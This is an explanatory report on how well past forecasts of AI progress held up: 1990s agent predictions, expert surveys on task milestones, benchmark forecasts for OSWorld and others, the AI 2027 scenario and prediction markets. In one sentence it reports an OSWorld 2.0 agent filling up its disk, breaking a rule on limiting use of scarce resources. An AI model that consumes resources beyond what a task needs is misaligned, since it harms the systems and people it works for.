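- The research firm Ovum expected sales of agent software in the United States and Europe to reach at least $3.9 billion by 2000, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995. That is growth of about 52% a year for five years.
- Guilfoyle, writing in 1995, expected agents to affect most new information technology within ten years and many consumer products to contain them.

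The Ovum forecast is hard to resolve, even though it gives a number and a date. A year before that date, Nwana and Ndumu could not tell who was making money from agents. Most of the start-ups they looked at were losing money, and many of the products were search engines that passed a query to other search engines. Companies also used agents to attract customers to other services, which left no separate revenue to count. The word "agent" had also lost much of its meaning, and Nwana had complained that vendors were selling disk compressors as "compression agents". Ovum's figure was very probably too high, but nobody can say by how much. Guilfoyle's forecast is even harder to resolve, because by 2005 almost any product could be said to be "affected". Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge.

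Nwana thought these predictions were too optimistic and gave a more cautious schedule. He expected basic mail filters and calendar schedulers in the short term. Within three to five years (by 1999 to 2001), he expected useful but limited web guides and memory aids, and agents that would do "some restricted buying and selling on our behalf". He thought agents that could learn, cooperate and negotiate well would take more than seven years.

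Of these forecasts, the one about buying describes something closest to a modern web agent. Its error depends on how "restricted" is interpreted. By about 2000, eBay's automatic bidding would raise a buyer's offer in steps up to a limit the buyer had set. If that counts as restricted buying, Nwana's forecast was right on time. If the agent has to use an ordinary company's website and complete the purchase, the first example in this record is the Southwest booking described earlier, and the error is about −24. The long-term forecast can't be scored the same way, because "more than seven years" only sets a minimum. It was correct in that no such agents existed by 2003.

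### Why the travel agent could not book the trip

Nwana and Ndumu use an example much like the flight forecast discussed earlier to explain what went wrong. A traveller wants to get from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. The promise was that a program acting as a personal travel agent would negotiate with other programs representing airlines, railways, hotels and car-hire firms, and produce an itinerary with little or no human help.

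The program first has to find out which companies sell what it needs. In 1999 this meant looking them up in a directory compiled and updated by hand. It then has to get a fare from the airline's web page. Web pages mixed the fare with layout instructions because they were written for people to look at. Researchers had programs that could learn where on a page the fare appeared, but these programs had to relearn the location whenever the airline redesigned the page.

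Two programs could exchange messages correctly and still fail if they used words differently. "First leg", for example, means one thing in a travel plan and something else elsewhere. Both programs therefore needed an ontology, an agreed list of terms with their meanings and the relations between them. Nwana and Ndumu thought the ontology problem was perhaps the main obstacle, and that most researchers were avoiding it. They doubted that even the car industry could easily agree on such a list for cars. The airline's website also relied on an old booking database that was never designed to exchange data with outside programs, so somebody had to write a translator for it.

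Researchers had made good progress only on planning, such as working out that the flight and hotel come before the taxi. Once it had a plan, the program still had to watch for strikes and bad weather, which meant reading news written in ordinary prose.

The 1990s agents assumed that thousands of companies would describe their services in a machine-readable form, using a shared vocabulary, and they would be of little use until that happened. A company had little reason to go first. Nwana and Ndumu recognised this difficulty but expected better standards to solve it, and they called it naive to hope for open agent systems on the web without solving the ontology problem. The web agents of the 2020s mostly avoided this problem. Their language models have learned from human writing what "first leg" means in context, and they can work from pages made for people, so a redesign does not necessarily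 stop them.

That solved the language problem but not the commercial one. Nwana and Ndumu noted that the companies holding the travel information all wanted to profit from it, and anti-bot systems still keep some agents out.

The 1990s researchers also anticipated some of the ways a working agent could do harm. Nwana imagined coming home from work to find that an agent had bought a used car. He also listed rules that Etzioni and Weld had proposed, including that an agent should limit its use of scarce resources and should not destructively alter the world. The OSWorld 2.0 agent that filled up its disk broke the rule about scarce resources.

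### Surveys from 2006 to 2013

When researchers resumed polling, they again asked about human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom report a vote at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 answers on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never".

A survey in 2012 and 2013 asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The 2040 figure was influenced by 72 respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and were committed to building it. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, while the medians for the other three groups, including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, were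 between 2048 and 2050. No such machine existed by the end of 2022, but that is very weak evidence against the forecast, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

A smaller poll, of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, asked about something closer to a single task. Their 50% years were 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. If GPT-4 could also pass a written test for nine-year-olds, the error on the school exams is at least +7, so even this group of enthusiasts guessed too late.

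## When did AI researchers expect everyday tasks to be done, and how far off were they?

The dates by which AI researchers in 2016 expected AI to do eleven everyday tasks have now passed. AI arguably did seven of the tasks early, mostly by two to four years, and all seven involve text or speech. The forecasts for physical chores were too early. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by 2022, and there is still no good evidence that one can. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys in the main series had no question about operating websites.

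### How the surveys worked

AI Impacts has run that series since 2016 with researchers from several universities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of these, 352 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the third, which went to authors from six conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents received $50 each because a pilot had shown that payment brought in more replies. About 15% of those contacted replied.

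AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey. The answers date from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of them after removing those it had invited by mistake.

All four surveys included a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

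| Survey dates | Authors invited from | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 6 conferences and journals | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 conferences and journals | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, 32 of them in 2016 and 2022 and 39 in 2023. Each respondent gave dates for only some of them. In 2023 each was asked about four, which gave about 250 estimates per task. In 2016 some tasks had only a couple of dozen estimates.

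Half the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them (a gamma distribution), which starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. They then averaged everyone's curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that AI can do the task within *t* years, the group's 50% year is the *t* at which

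(*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n* = 0.5

This is usually not the same as the median of everyone's 50% years. Suppose three researchers give a task even odds of being done within 3, 5 and 40 years, and each thinks the chance that it is still undone halves again after every further period of that length. The median of their answers is 5 years, but the average of their probability curves doesn't reach one half until about 6.7 years. A minority who expect a task to take decades can therefore make the group's date somewhat later, even when most people expect the task to be done soon.

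The surveys sampled people who publish research, and 82% of respondents in 2016 worked in universities. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the 2024 survey think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used for recruitment. Employees there see new systems months before anyone else, so underrepresenting them could affect forecasts a few years ahead.

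### The forecasts and what happened

The table converts the 2016 results, which are in years from the survey, into calendar years. The task descriptions specify how well AI must perform but not how to test it, so the dates in the third column are rough judgments. As before, a positive error means AI did the task earlier than forecast, and the error for an unfinished task assumes AI will do it by the end of 2026.

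| Task | 50% year | When AI arguably did it | Error | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searchable factual questions from the internet | 2023 | 2021 to 2025 | +2 to −2 | Nobody compared AI with experts on the topic |
| Answer open-ended factual questions from the internet | 2026 | 2021 to 2025 | +5 to +1 | Same |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | +4 | "Good" is a matter of opinion |
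| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | By 2023 | +1 or more | Quality varies by language |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | 2022 | +2 | Invented phrases |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | About 2023 | +2 | Expert listeners may still notice |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | 2022 | +4 | AI detectors |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2021 | +3 | Possible memorisation |
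| Handle telephone banking | 2024 | No clear case | −2 at best | Some banks already use voice bots |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | No clear case | −4 at best | Robots can do it slowly |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No clear case | −2 at best | Robots can do simple builds |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not due | – | – |
| Build a payment site (2023 survey) | 2028 or earlier | About 2025 | Up to +3 | Security, and steps only a person can take |

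The essay had to earn high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors". When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could write an acceptable answer to a question about the whaling industry. Because the text was new, software that looks for copied passages would not flag it. A few months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes essays. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to schools, added a detector for AI writing in April 2023. If that counts as a plagiarism detector, one could argue that AI had not met the standard, though such detectors miss some AI writing and flag some human writing.

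For translation, the survey only required AI to match someone who speaks both languages but has no training in translation. By 2023 chatbots very probably met that standard for the most widely spoken languages. Matching professional translators is much harder. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its system had done so on Chinese news, but when Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed judges whole documents instead of single sentences, the judges preferred the human translations.

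Whether AI can transcribe speech as well as a person depends on whether you measure average accuracy or the worst mistakes. OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, came close to human accuracy on English speech. Allison Koenecke and colleagues later found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said, a mistake people rarely make even when noise causes them to miss words.

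The Python task was to write clean code for a simple method such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a specification and a few examples. OpenAI's Codex could write such code in 2021, but it had seen quicksort many times in its training data, so it wasn't relying only on the specification and examples. Its code would satisfy anyone who wanted a working program, but testing whether AI could work out a method for itself would require a less familiar problem.

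Telephone banking is the task on the list most like running an errand. It covers one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card, and the system must not annoy customers more than people do. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had introduced a voice bot, reversed a decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs. The bank had said the bot was reducing calls, but the Finance Sector Union said call volumes were rising. One bank's reversal doesn't show that the task was impossible, but it makes it hard to count the task as done.

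AI Impacts added the task of building a payment site in 2023. The AI has to build the pages, the server software and a secure link to a payment service from specifications, with no further help. Coding agents could produce a working version by about 2025. It is less certain that the result is secure enough to take customers' card details, and a payment company will usually want a real person or business to open the account.

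The combined estimate for retail work is 2031. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected it in about 10 years, which would be this year, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in about 20.

### One forecast worked through

In the first row, much depends on the wording. Forty-six researchers estimated when AI would answer "easily Googleable" factual questions, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, better than an expert on the topic with internet access. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 7.2 years, or by the second half of 2023.

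WebGPT is the earliest candidate. In December 2021, it narrowly beat people using the same browser, which gives an error of 2023 − 2021 = +2 years. But those people were not experts on the topics. The questions also asked for explanations, so the result is better evidence for the second row, where the examples include why the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave. The forecast for that row was 2026, which makes the error +5 years.

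A stricter judge might date the milestone to July 2025, when ChatGPT agent far outscored people on BrowseComp. Measured against that date, the first forecast was two years too early and the second was one year too late. BrowseComp is also an imperfect match, since its questions are about as far from easily searchable as its makers could make them.

It may be impossible to show that AI beats an expert on easy questions, because an expert with a search engine will get nearly all of them right. If the expert scores 98% and the AI 99%, a study would have to ask each of them about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody has much reason to run such a study, because a user wouldn't notice the difference.

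In the 2023 survey, a task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. By this definition, WebGPT's task was probably feasible by late 2020, and every positive error in the table could grow by as much as a year. The negative errors are also less certain, because a laboratory might have been able to build a laundry robot even if nobody wanted to pay for one.

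For most purposes, then, the forecast for simple factual questions was about right, and the one for open-ended questions was too late.

### Were researchers too slow?

People often say that AI researchers keep underestimating AI. The table gives some support to this, but only for one kind of task.

| Kind of task | Early | Depends on the reading | Overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, speech and code (9 tasks) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
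| Physical (2 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

No task is clearly in the category "done, but late", partly because of the timing of the count. The three overdue tasks will move into that category if AI ever does them.

A 50% year should be too late about half the time. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the tasks were independent, seven or more of the eleven tasks would come early about 27% of the time, so that result is not very surprising. The result for the nine tasks that need no robot looks more like a real bias, because seven or more of them would come early only about 9% of the time. If the factual questions also count as early, the comparison is with eight or more coming early, which would happen about 2% of the time.

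But these tasks are far from independent. Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, account for most of the early successes, and most of those came between 2021 and 2023. The researchers answered a year before Google published the design these models rely on, so the seven early results are closer to one surprise than to seven. Someone checking the forecasts in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, would have found that AI had written simple code early, that WebGPT arguably met another forecast, and that the laundry forecast was about to fail. Few people would have concluded from this that the researchers were too cautious.

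The eleven tasks are also a selection from the 32 in the 2016 survey. Most of the other 21 concern games, mathematics, music or technical problems in machine learning, and some of the forecasts for them had larger errors. Researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics exam, in about 2050. In November 2025, about 25 years earlier than forecast (an error of +25), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90.

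Researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2 at least half the time by 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, but it never showed that it could win that often against the very best. DeepMind then moved on to other work, so the milestone may be overdue only because people lost interest.

The researchers expected AI to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" in only 5.6 years, sooner than it would translate, write essays or write simple code, but those three tasks came first. The wording helps explain the mistake, because folding whatever is in the basket to that standard is quite different from folding one towel in a laboratory. By 2025 several companies had shown robots folding shirts and towels, generally more slowly than a person would.

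### How the dates moved

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' 50% year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. On average, it moved one year earlier. That is a surprisingly small change, given that ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys. The average wait from the survey to the 50% year fell by more, a bit over two years, because more than a year had also passed.

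The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over the same period. A task that researchers already expected in six or seven years couldn't move nearly that far, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Inviting a larger group in 2023 probably didn't cause the change, because respondents from the original two conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's.

In October 2023, the group expected AI to do every task in the table by 2033 except retail work, which it expected later than the 2031 date from the first survey. The tasks it expected by 2028 included the payment site. Its forecast for folding laundry had moved from 2022 to some point in the following ten years.

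In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare later forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and find that the expected dates had moved further away for 15 of them. The 18 tasks are presumably those in the chart of the 2016 results, which showed the same number.

Some of the dates had to move later. Everyone's curve starts on the day of the survey, so the group can't say that AI did a task last year, and four of the 18 dates forecast in 2016, including those for laundry and StarCraft, had passed by October 2023. At least 11 other dates moved later without having to. The 18 tasks also included translation, transcription, reading aloud and the history essay. Only three dates moved earlier, so at least one of these four moved later, although AI could arguably do all four by then. Respondents may have applied the exact wording ("as well as", "can't be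 distinguished from") more strictly once they had used AI and seen its mistakes. They may also have known little about tasks outside their own specialty. Either explanation is a reason not to use these forecasts as a record of what AI could already do.

Forecasts for AI in general moved earlier even as those for everyday tasks moved later. Over the four surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The HLMI date has moved earlier by more than two years for each year that has passed since 2016, whereas published forecasts drifted later for much of the twentieth century.

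It's too early to score the HLMI forecasts. The 2016 group gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, so its absence is only weak evidence against their forecast. The 2023 group gave a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single 50% year, and suggests a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range combines forecasts for tasks with forecasts for occupations, which give dates decades later.

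### The question about websites

None of the 39 tasks involves operating a website for someone, though three come close. Answering questions from the internet requires searching and reading, but not filling in forms or buying anything. In the payment task, AI builds a shop's website but doesn't have to buy anything from it. Telephone banking includes explaining to a customer how to use the bank's website, but the customer does the clicking.

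The omission of web tasks is understandable in 2016, because OpenAI released MiniWoB, a set of miniature web tasks, about six months after the survey. By October 2023, the web-task benchmark WebArena had been out for three months, but the seven tasks AI Impacts added to the survey that year were mostly technical. They included fine-tuning a language model, repairing a security flaw, writing a machine-learning paper and wiring a house.

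So these three surveys contain no forecast to compare with the dates on which web agents succeeded. For related tasks, researchers' forecasts were too late when AI only has to produce good text, but too early for telephone banking, where it may also have to change something in a customer's account. Booking a flight is more like telephone banking, so their forecasts for it would not necessarily have been too late.

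### Other surveys of researchers

Researchers ran two surveys between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. It asked what share of all the tasks people are paid to do could feasibly be automated, rather than listing individual tasks. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

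The five-year forecast of 40% came due in 2023, and whether it was accurate depends almost entirely on how automation is measured. In June 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 60 to 70% of employees' time, which would make 40% too low. In late 2025 the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, found that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. By that measure, 40% would be far too high even two years after the deadline. McKinsey divided jobs into small activities and judged whether a machine could do each one, while the freelance test required finished work that a client would accept. The researchers who answered in 2018 may have had either measure in mind, or neither.

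*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used. They expected AI to do many tasks sooner than the 2016 group had. This was the right direction for much of what language models later did, but the 2019 group also expected AI to assemble any LEGO set sooner. The 2016 date for that was already too early, so three more years of information seem to have made this forecast worse.

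A smaller study, *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), is the best match for household errands. It asked 65 AI specialists, 29 in the United Kingdom and 36 in Japan, how much of the time people spend on each of 17 household and care tasks could be automated. Their average estimate for ten years ahead was 39%, ranging from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping. The British specialists expected more automation than the Japanese ones, 42% compared with 36%.

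These forecasts can't be checked until the early 2030s, and even then they will be hard to score. A forecast that 59% of shopping time will be automatable could come true if AI plans the meals and fills the online basket while a person still puts the food away. It could also come true with very little AI, since a shop that keeps last week's order on file already saves its customers much of that time.

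## How well did forecasters predict scores on computer-use tests?

In a survey at the end of 2024, people who follow AI closely forecast scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. The scenario *AI 2027* forecast 65% by mid-2025, but an agent passed that score in early October.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and the background information given with them. For OSWorld, AI Digest told participants that the best AI system had scored 24.5% and college students 72.4%, and asked them to predict the best AI score by 31 December 2025. Of the 421 participants, 352 answered this question.

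The participants, most of them fairly junior, expected AI to improve quickly. Ninety percent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, whereas the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. Three quarters of the participants also gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This group was probably more likely than other large groups to overestimate AI's score on this test, but its median forecast was still too low.

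That error looks smaller next to how much the score rose during the year:

share of the gain foreseen = (forecast − starting score) / (result − starting score) = (60 − 24.5) / (72.6 − 24.5) ≈ 74%

With the 66.3% that Epoch AI first reported as the result, the share would be 85%.

The median forecast already assumed that progress would speed up. The best score had risen by about 12 points in the eight months after OSWorld came out, and another year at that pace would have brought it to only 43%. The score had also doubled in those eight months, and if it had kept doubling at that rate, it would have reached about 69% by the end of 2025, closer to the result than the median forecast was. That extrapolation would have been hard to justify at the time, because two scores don't establish a trend and a percentage can't keep doubling for long.

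Participants could also give an 80% interval, and 127 gave a valid one for OSWorld. Epoch AI reported that 85.8% of these intervals (109) contained the result, compared with the 80% (about 102) expected from good calibration. Because all the intervals were for the same outcome, this mostly shows that the result didn't surprise the group much, and it is only weak evidence that the intervals were slightly too wide. If the best score had been 95%, most of the intervals would probably have missed it, however sensible they were in 2024.

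### Why some people guessed high and others low

A few dozen participants explained their answers. Those with high forecasts for OSWorld tended to see the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that researchers would solve by spending more time on them. Those with low forecasts thought the test required a model to understand images as well as text, and language models were bad at this.

The engineering argument held up better. Simular's Agent S3 achieved the winning score of 72.6%, and *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports how much each change contributed. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, Agent S3 scored 62.6%, 13.8 points more than Simular's previous agent. Running it ten times on each task and having a program called Behavior Judge choose one of the runs raised the score to 69.9%. Using Claude Opus 4.5 alongside GPT-5 raised it to 72.6%. Better software and extra attempts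 therefore added about 21 points without a change of model.

Epoch AI considers the argument about images overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen. Few forecasters knew this at the time. Those who predicted low scores may have correctly judged how hard it is to use a computer by sight but overestimated how much the test required it.

### The other benchmarks

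The survey also covered four other benchmarks, all closer to AI research, programming or mathematics than to errands. The last column uses the formula above, with the best scores from before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of the gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (short computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
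| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

The forecast for OSWorld was the second-worst underestimate. The low forecasts for Cybench reflected expectations about companies more than about AI's abilities. Many participants expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. The survey had also given participants an outdated starting score. Binksmith and colleagues didn't know at the time that an American government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1.

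The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, already above earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025. Participants who answered after the announcement guessed somewhat too high. The overall median of 40% combines the two groups, whose errors partly cancelled out.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. Their average accuracy score across the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The result is weak evidence about people who think HLMI is many decades away, because hardly any of them took part.

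Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted scores that were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which was nearly the opposite of the group's error on computer use. Like the group, she greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She points out that her errors reverse the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

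### The forecasts in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, on 3 April 2025. In its footnotes, they forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and that the leading company's public model would score 80% in early 2026.

| Date | Best score | Version of the test |
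|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 38% | Original |
| Mid-July 2025 | 45.2% | Original |
| End of July 2025 | 56.0% | Verified |
| 29 September 2025 | About 62% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Verified |
| 2 October 2025 | 69.9% (Agent S3, ten attempts per task) | Verified |
| 20 April 2026 | 80.4% (H Company's Holo3) | Verified |

On these figures, an agent passed 65% on 2 October 2025, which was either one or three months late, depending on what "mid-2025" means. An AI 2027 co-author, commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), said that it meant the end of August but conceded that the middle of the year was also a natural reading. The end of August was 150 days after the scenario's publication, and an agent took 182 days to pass 65%, so progress ran at about 82% of the forecast pace, or about half if measured against 1 July.

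The post was published in mid-July, when the best score was still 20 points short. It suggested that the benchmark forecasts might take six months to come true instead of three, which was almost exactly right for OSWorld. It also discussed stretching the rest of the scenario by the same factor, which would have put the 80% score in 2027. AI reached 80% in April 2026. The co-author counts "early 2026" as ending on 30 April, so that forecast came true ten days before its deadline.

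Scores rose unevenly, so how accurate the forecasts looked depended heavily on when they were checked. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written less than three months after the July post, concluded that the scenario's forecasts for August had been accurate and only weeks late. A commenter there objected that the scenario referred to the original OSWorld, while the later scores came from the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. He estimated that the best system would have scored only about 55.6% on the original.

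It's hard to tell whether he was right, because the repairs lowered Operator's score but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 28% to about 36%. The benchmark's developers had stopped reporting new scores for the original version by then, so nobody can say with confidence when an agent would have passed 65% on it.

The ten attempts also make it harder to say when an agent reached 65%. With only one attempt per task, Simular's agent scored 66.0% in the official results of December 2025. A judge who allows only one attempt might date the 65% score to as late as that month, more than three months after the latest reading of the forecast's deadline.

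The OSWorld forecast was one of the scenario's more accurate ones. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical forecasts ran at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Digest participants also overestimated progress on that test. The co-authors had said that the scenario was faster than their median expectation, so they should have expected roughly this moderate delay.

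### Prediction sites

AI Digest's question about OSWorld also appeared on two public forecasting sites. Few people answered it there, but their forecasts were much closer to the actual score than the survey's.

| Source | Date of forecast | People | Middle forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 352 | 60% | 12.6 points too low |
| Manifold, cash version | February 2025 | 9 | About 74% | About 1 point too high |
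| Metaculus | June 2025 | 11 | 72.3% | 0.3 points too low |

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) combines individual forecasts into one. In June 2025, forecasters collectively gave even odds that the best score would fall between 62.9% and 82.3%. A later copy on Metaculus shows 12 forecasters and an estimate of 71.9%.

The Metaculus forecasters deserve some credit, because the best score was still below 50% in June and they expected it to rise by more than 20 points in half a year. But their tiny error was mostly luck. Their forecast was so spread out that, even if their probabilities were exactly right, the result had only about a 2% chance of landing within 0.3 points of the middle of their forecast. They also had about five months more information than the survey participants, and eleven people who chose to answer an obscure question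 aren't a good sample of forecasters.

On Manifold, traders buy and sell shares in each possible answer, so prices can be read as probabilities. The cash version of Manifold's question divided the possible scores into seven ranges. It closed on 12 February 2025 because the site was ending cash markets. Traders gave a 24% chance to a score of 80–90%, the range they thought most likely, and a 21% chance to 70–80%, the correct range. The median forecast of about 74% in the table is an estimate from these prices, and it assumes that all scores between 70% and 80% were equally likely. The nine traders' probabilities were widely spread, with a 14% chance of a score below 50% and a 13% chance of one above 90%.

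Manifold's play-money version of the same question had 34 traders and stayed open until the end of the year. Its result depended heavily on decisions about what to count. When the developers moved to OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, Lifland, who decided the survey's results, wrote that he would try to estimate the best score on the original test or else cancel the question. AI Digest eventually accepted a score from OSWorld-Verified. The winning answer on Manifold was 70–80%, but it would have been 60–70% under the 66.3% score that Epoch AI first reported.

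The rules also excluded any method that tries a task several times and lets the benchmark's scoring program pick the best attempt, since the students had only one try and could not see their scores. One trader argued that Agent S3 complied because its ten attempts were not really independent. A better defence is that Behavior Judge chooses between the runs without seeing the benchmark's scores. The rule that computing for a task could cost no more than paying a person to do it may have been harder to meet. At a wage of $30 an hour, the limit for a typical two-minute task is about $1, and ten runs of a leading model could easily cost more.

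### Forecasts for other years

Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey about WebArena, the test on mock websites, in 2023 or 2024, so the record of numerical forecasts for computer use covers little more than one benchmark and one year. That is little evidence for judging whether forecasters are generally too cautious about this ability, especially as the same people were too optimistic about software repair in the same survey.

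AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. One question concerns the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies this question, and its 63 traders' prices imply a middle forecast of just under four months for the doubling time. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so even a perfect forecast of this number would not show when AI could use an airline's website.

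In another Manifold market, traders predict when in 2026 agents will come close to the maximum score on OSWorld-Verified. According to the market's description, the best systems had reached 84.4% of human performance, which corresponds to a score of about 61%. By July 2026, the best official score had risen to 90.2%, far above the human score. One trader asked what would happen if agents did not come close to the maximum by the end of the year.

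Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover everyday tasks as well as test scores. In January she was about 80% confident that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. It would have to find a date, write the invitation, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. She was equally confident that AI would still be unable to organise an ordinary wedding for 100 guests. No benchmark will settle either forecast. Where a proper test would cost too much, she plans to rely on the judgment of friends who know current AI systems well.

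## Were forecasts of useful personal assistants as accurate?

Forecasts of working assistants were mostly too early, at least those for 2025, even though OSWorld scores rose faster that year than most forecasters expected. A scenario written in 2021, which predicted them for 2026, was more accurate. Some forecasts for harder errands, such as filing a small business's tax return, cannot be judged yet, but the evidence so far favours later dates.

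### The year of the assistant

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In the part about 2022, people dream of an assistant that takes an instruction such as "Buy me a USB stick", searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and buys one. Most such programs fail in 2023, and the excitement fades in 2024. In 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", and AI does what people in 2021 had hoped it would.

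In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said he felt good about his assistant forecast and called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. He had expected companies to build assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. He also said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

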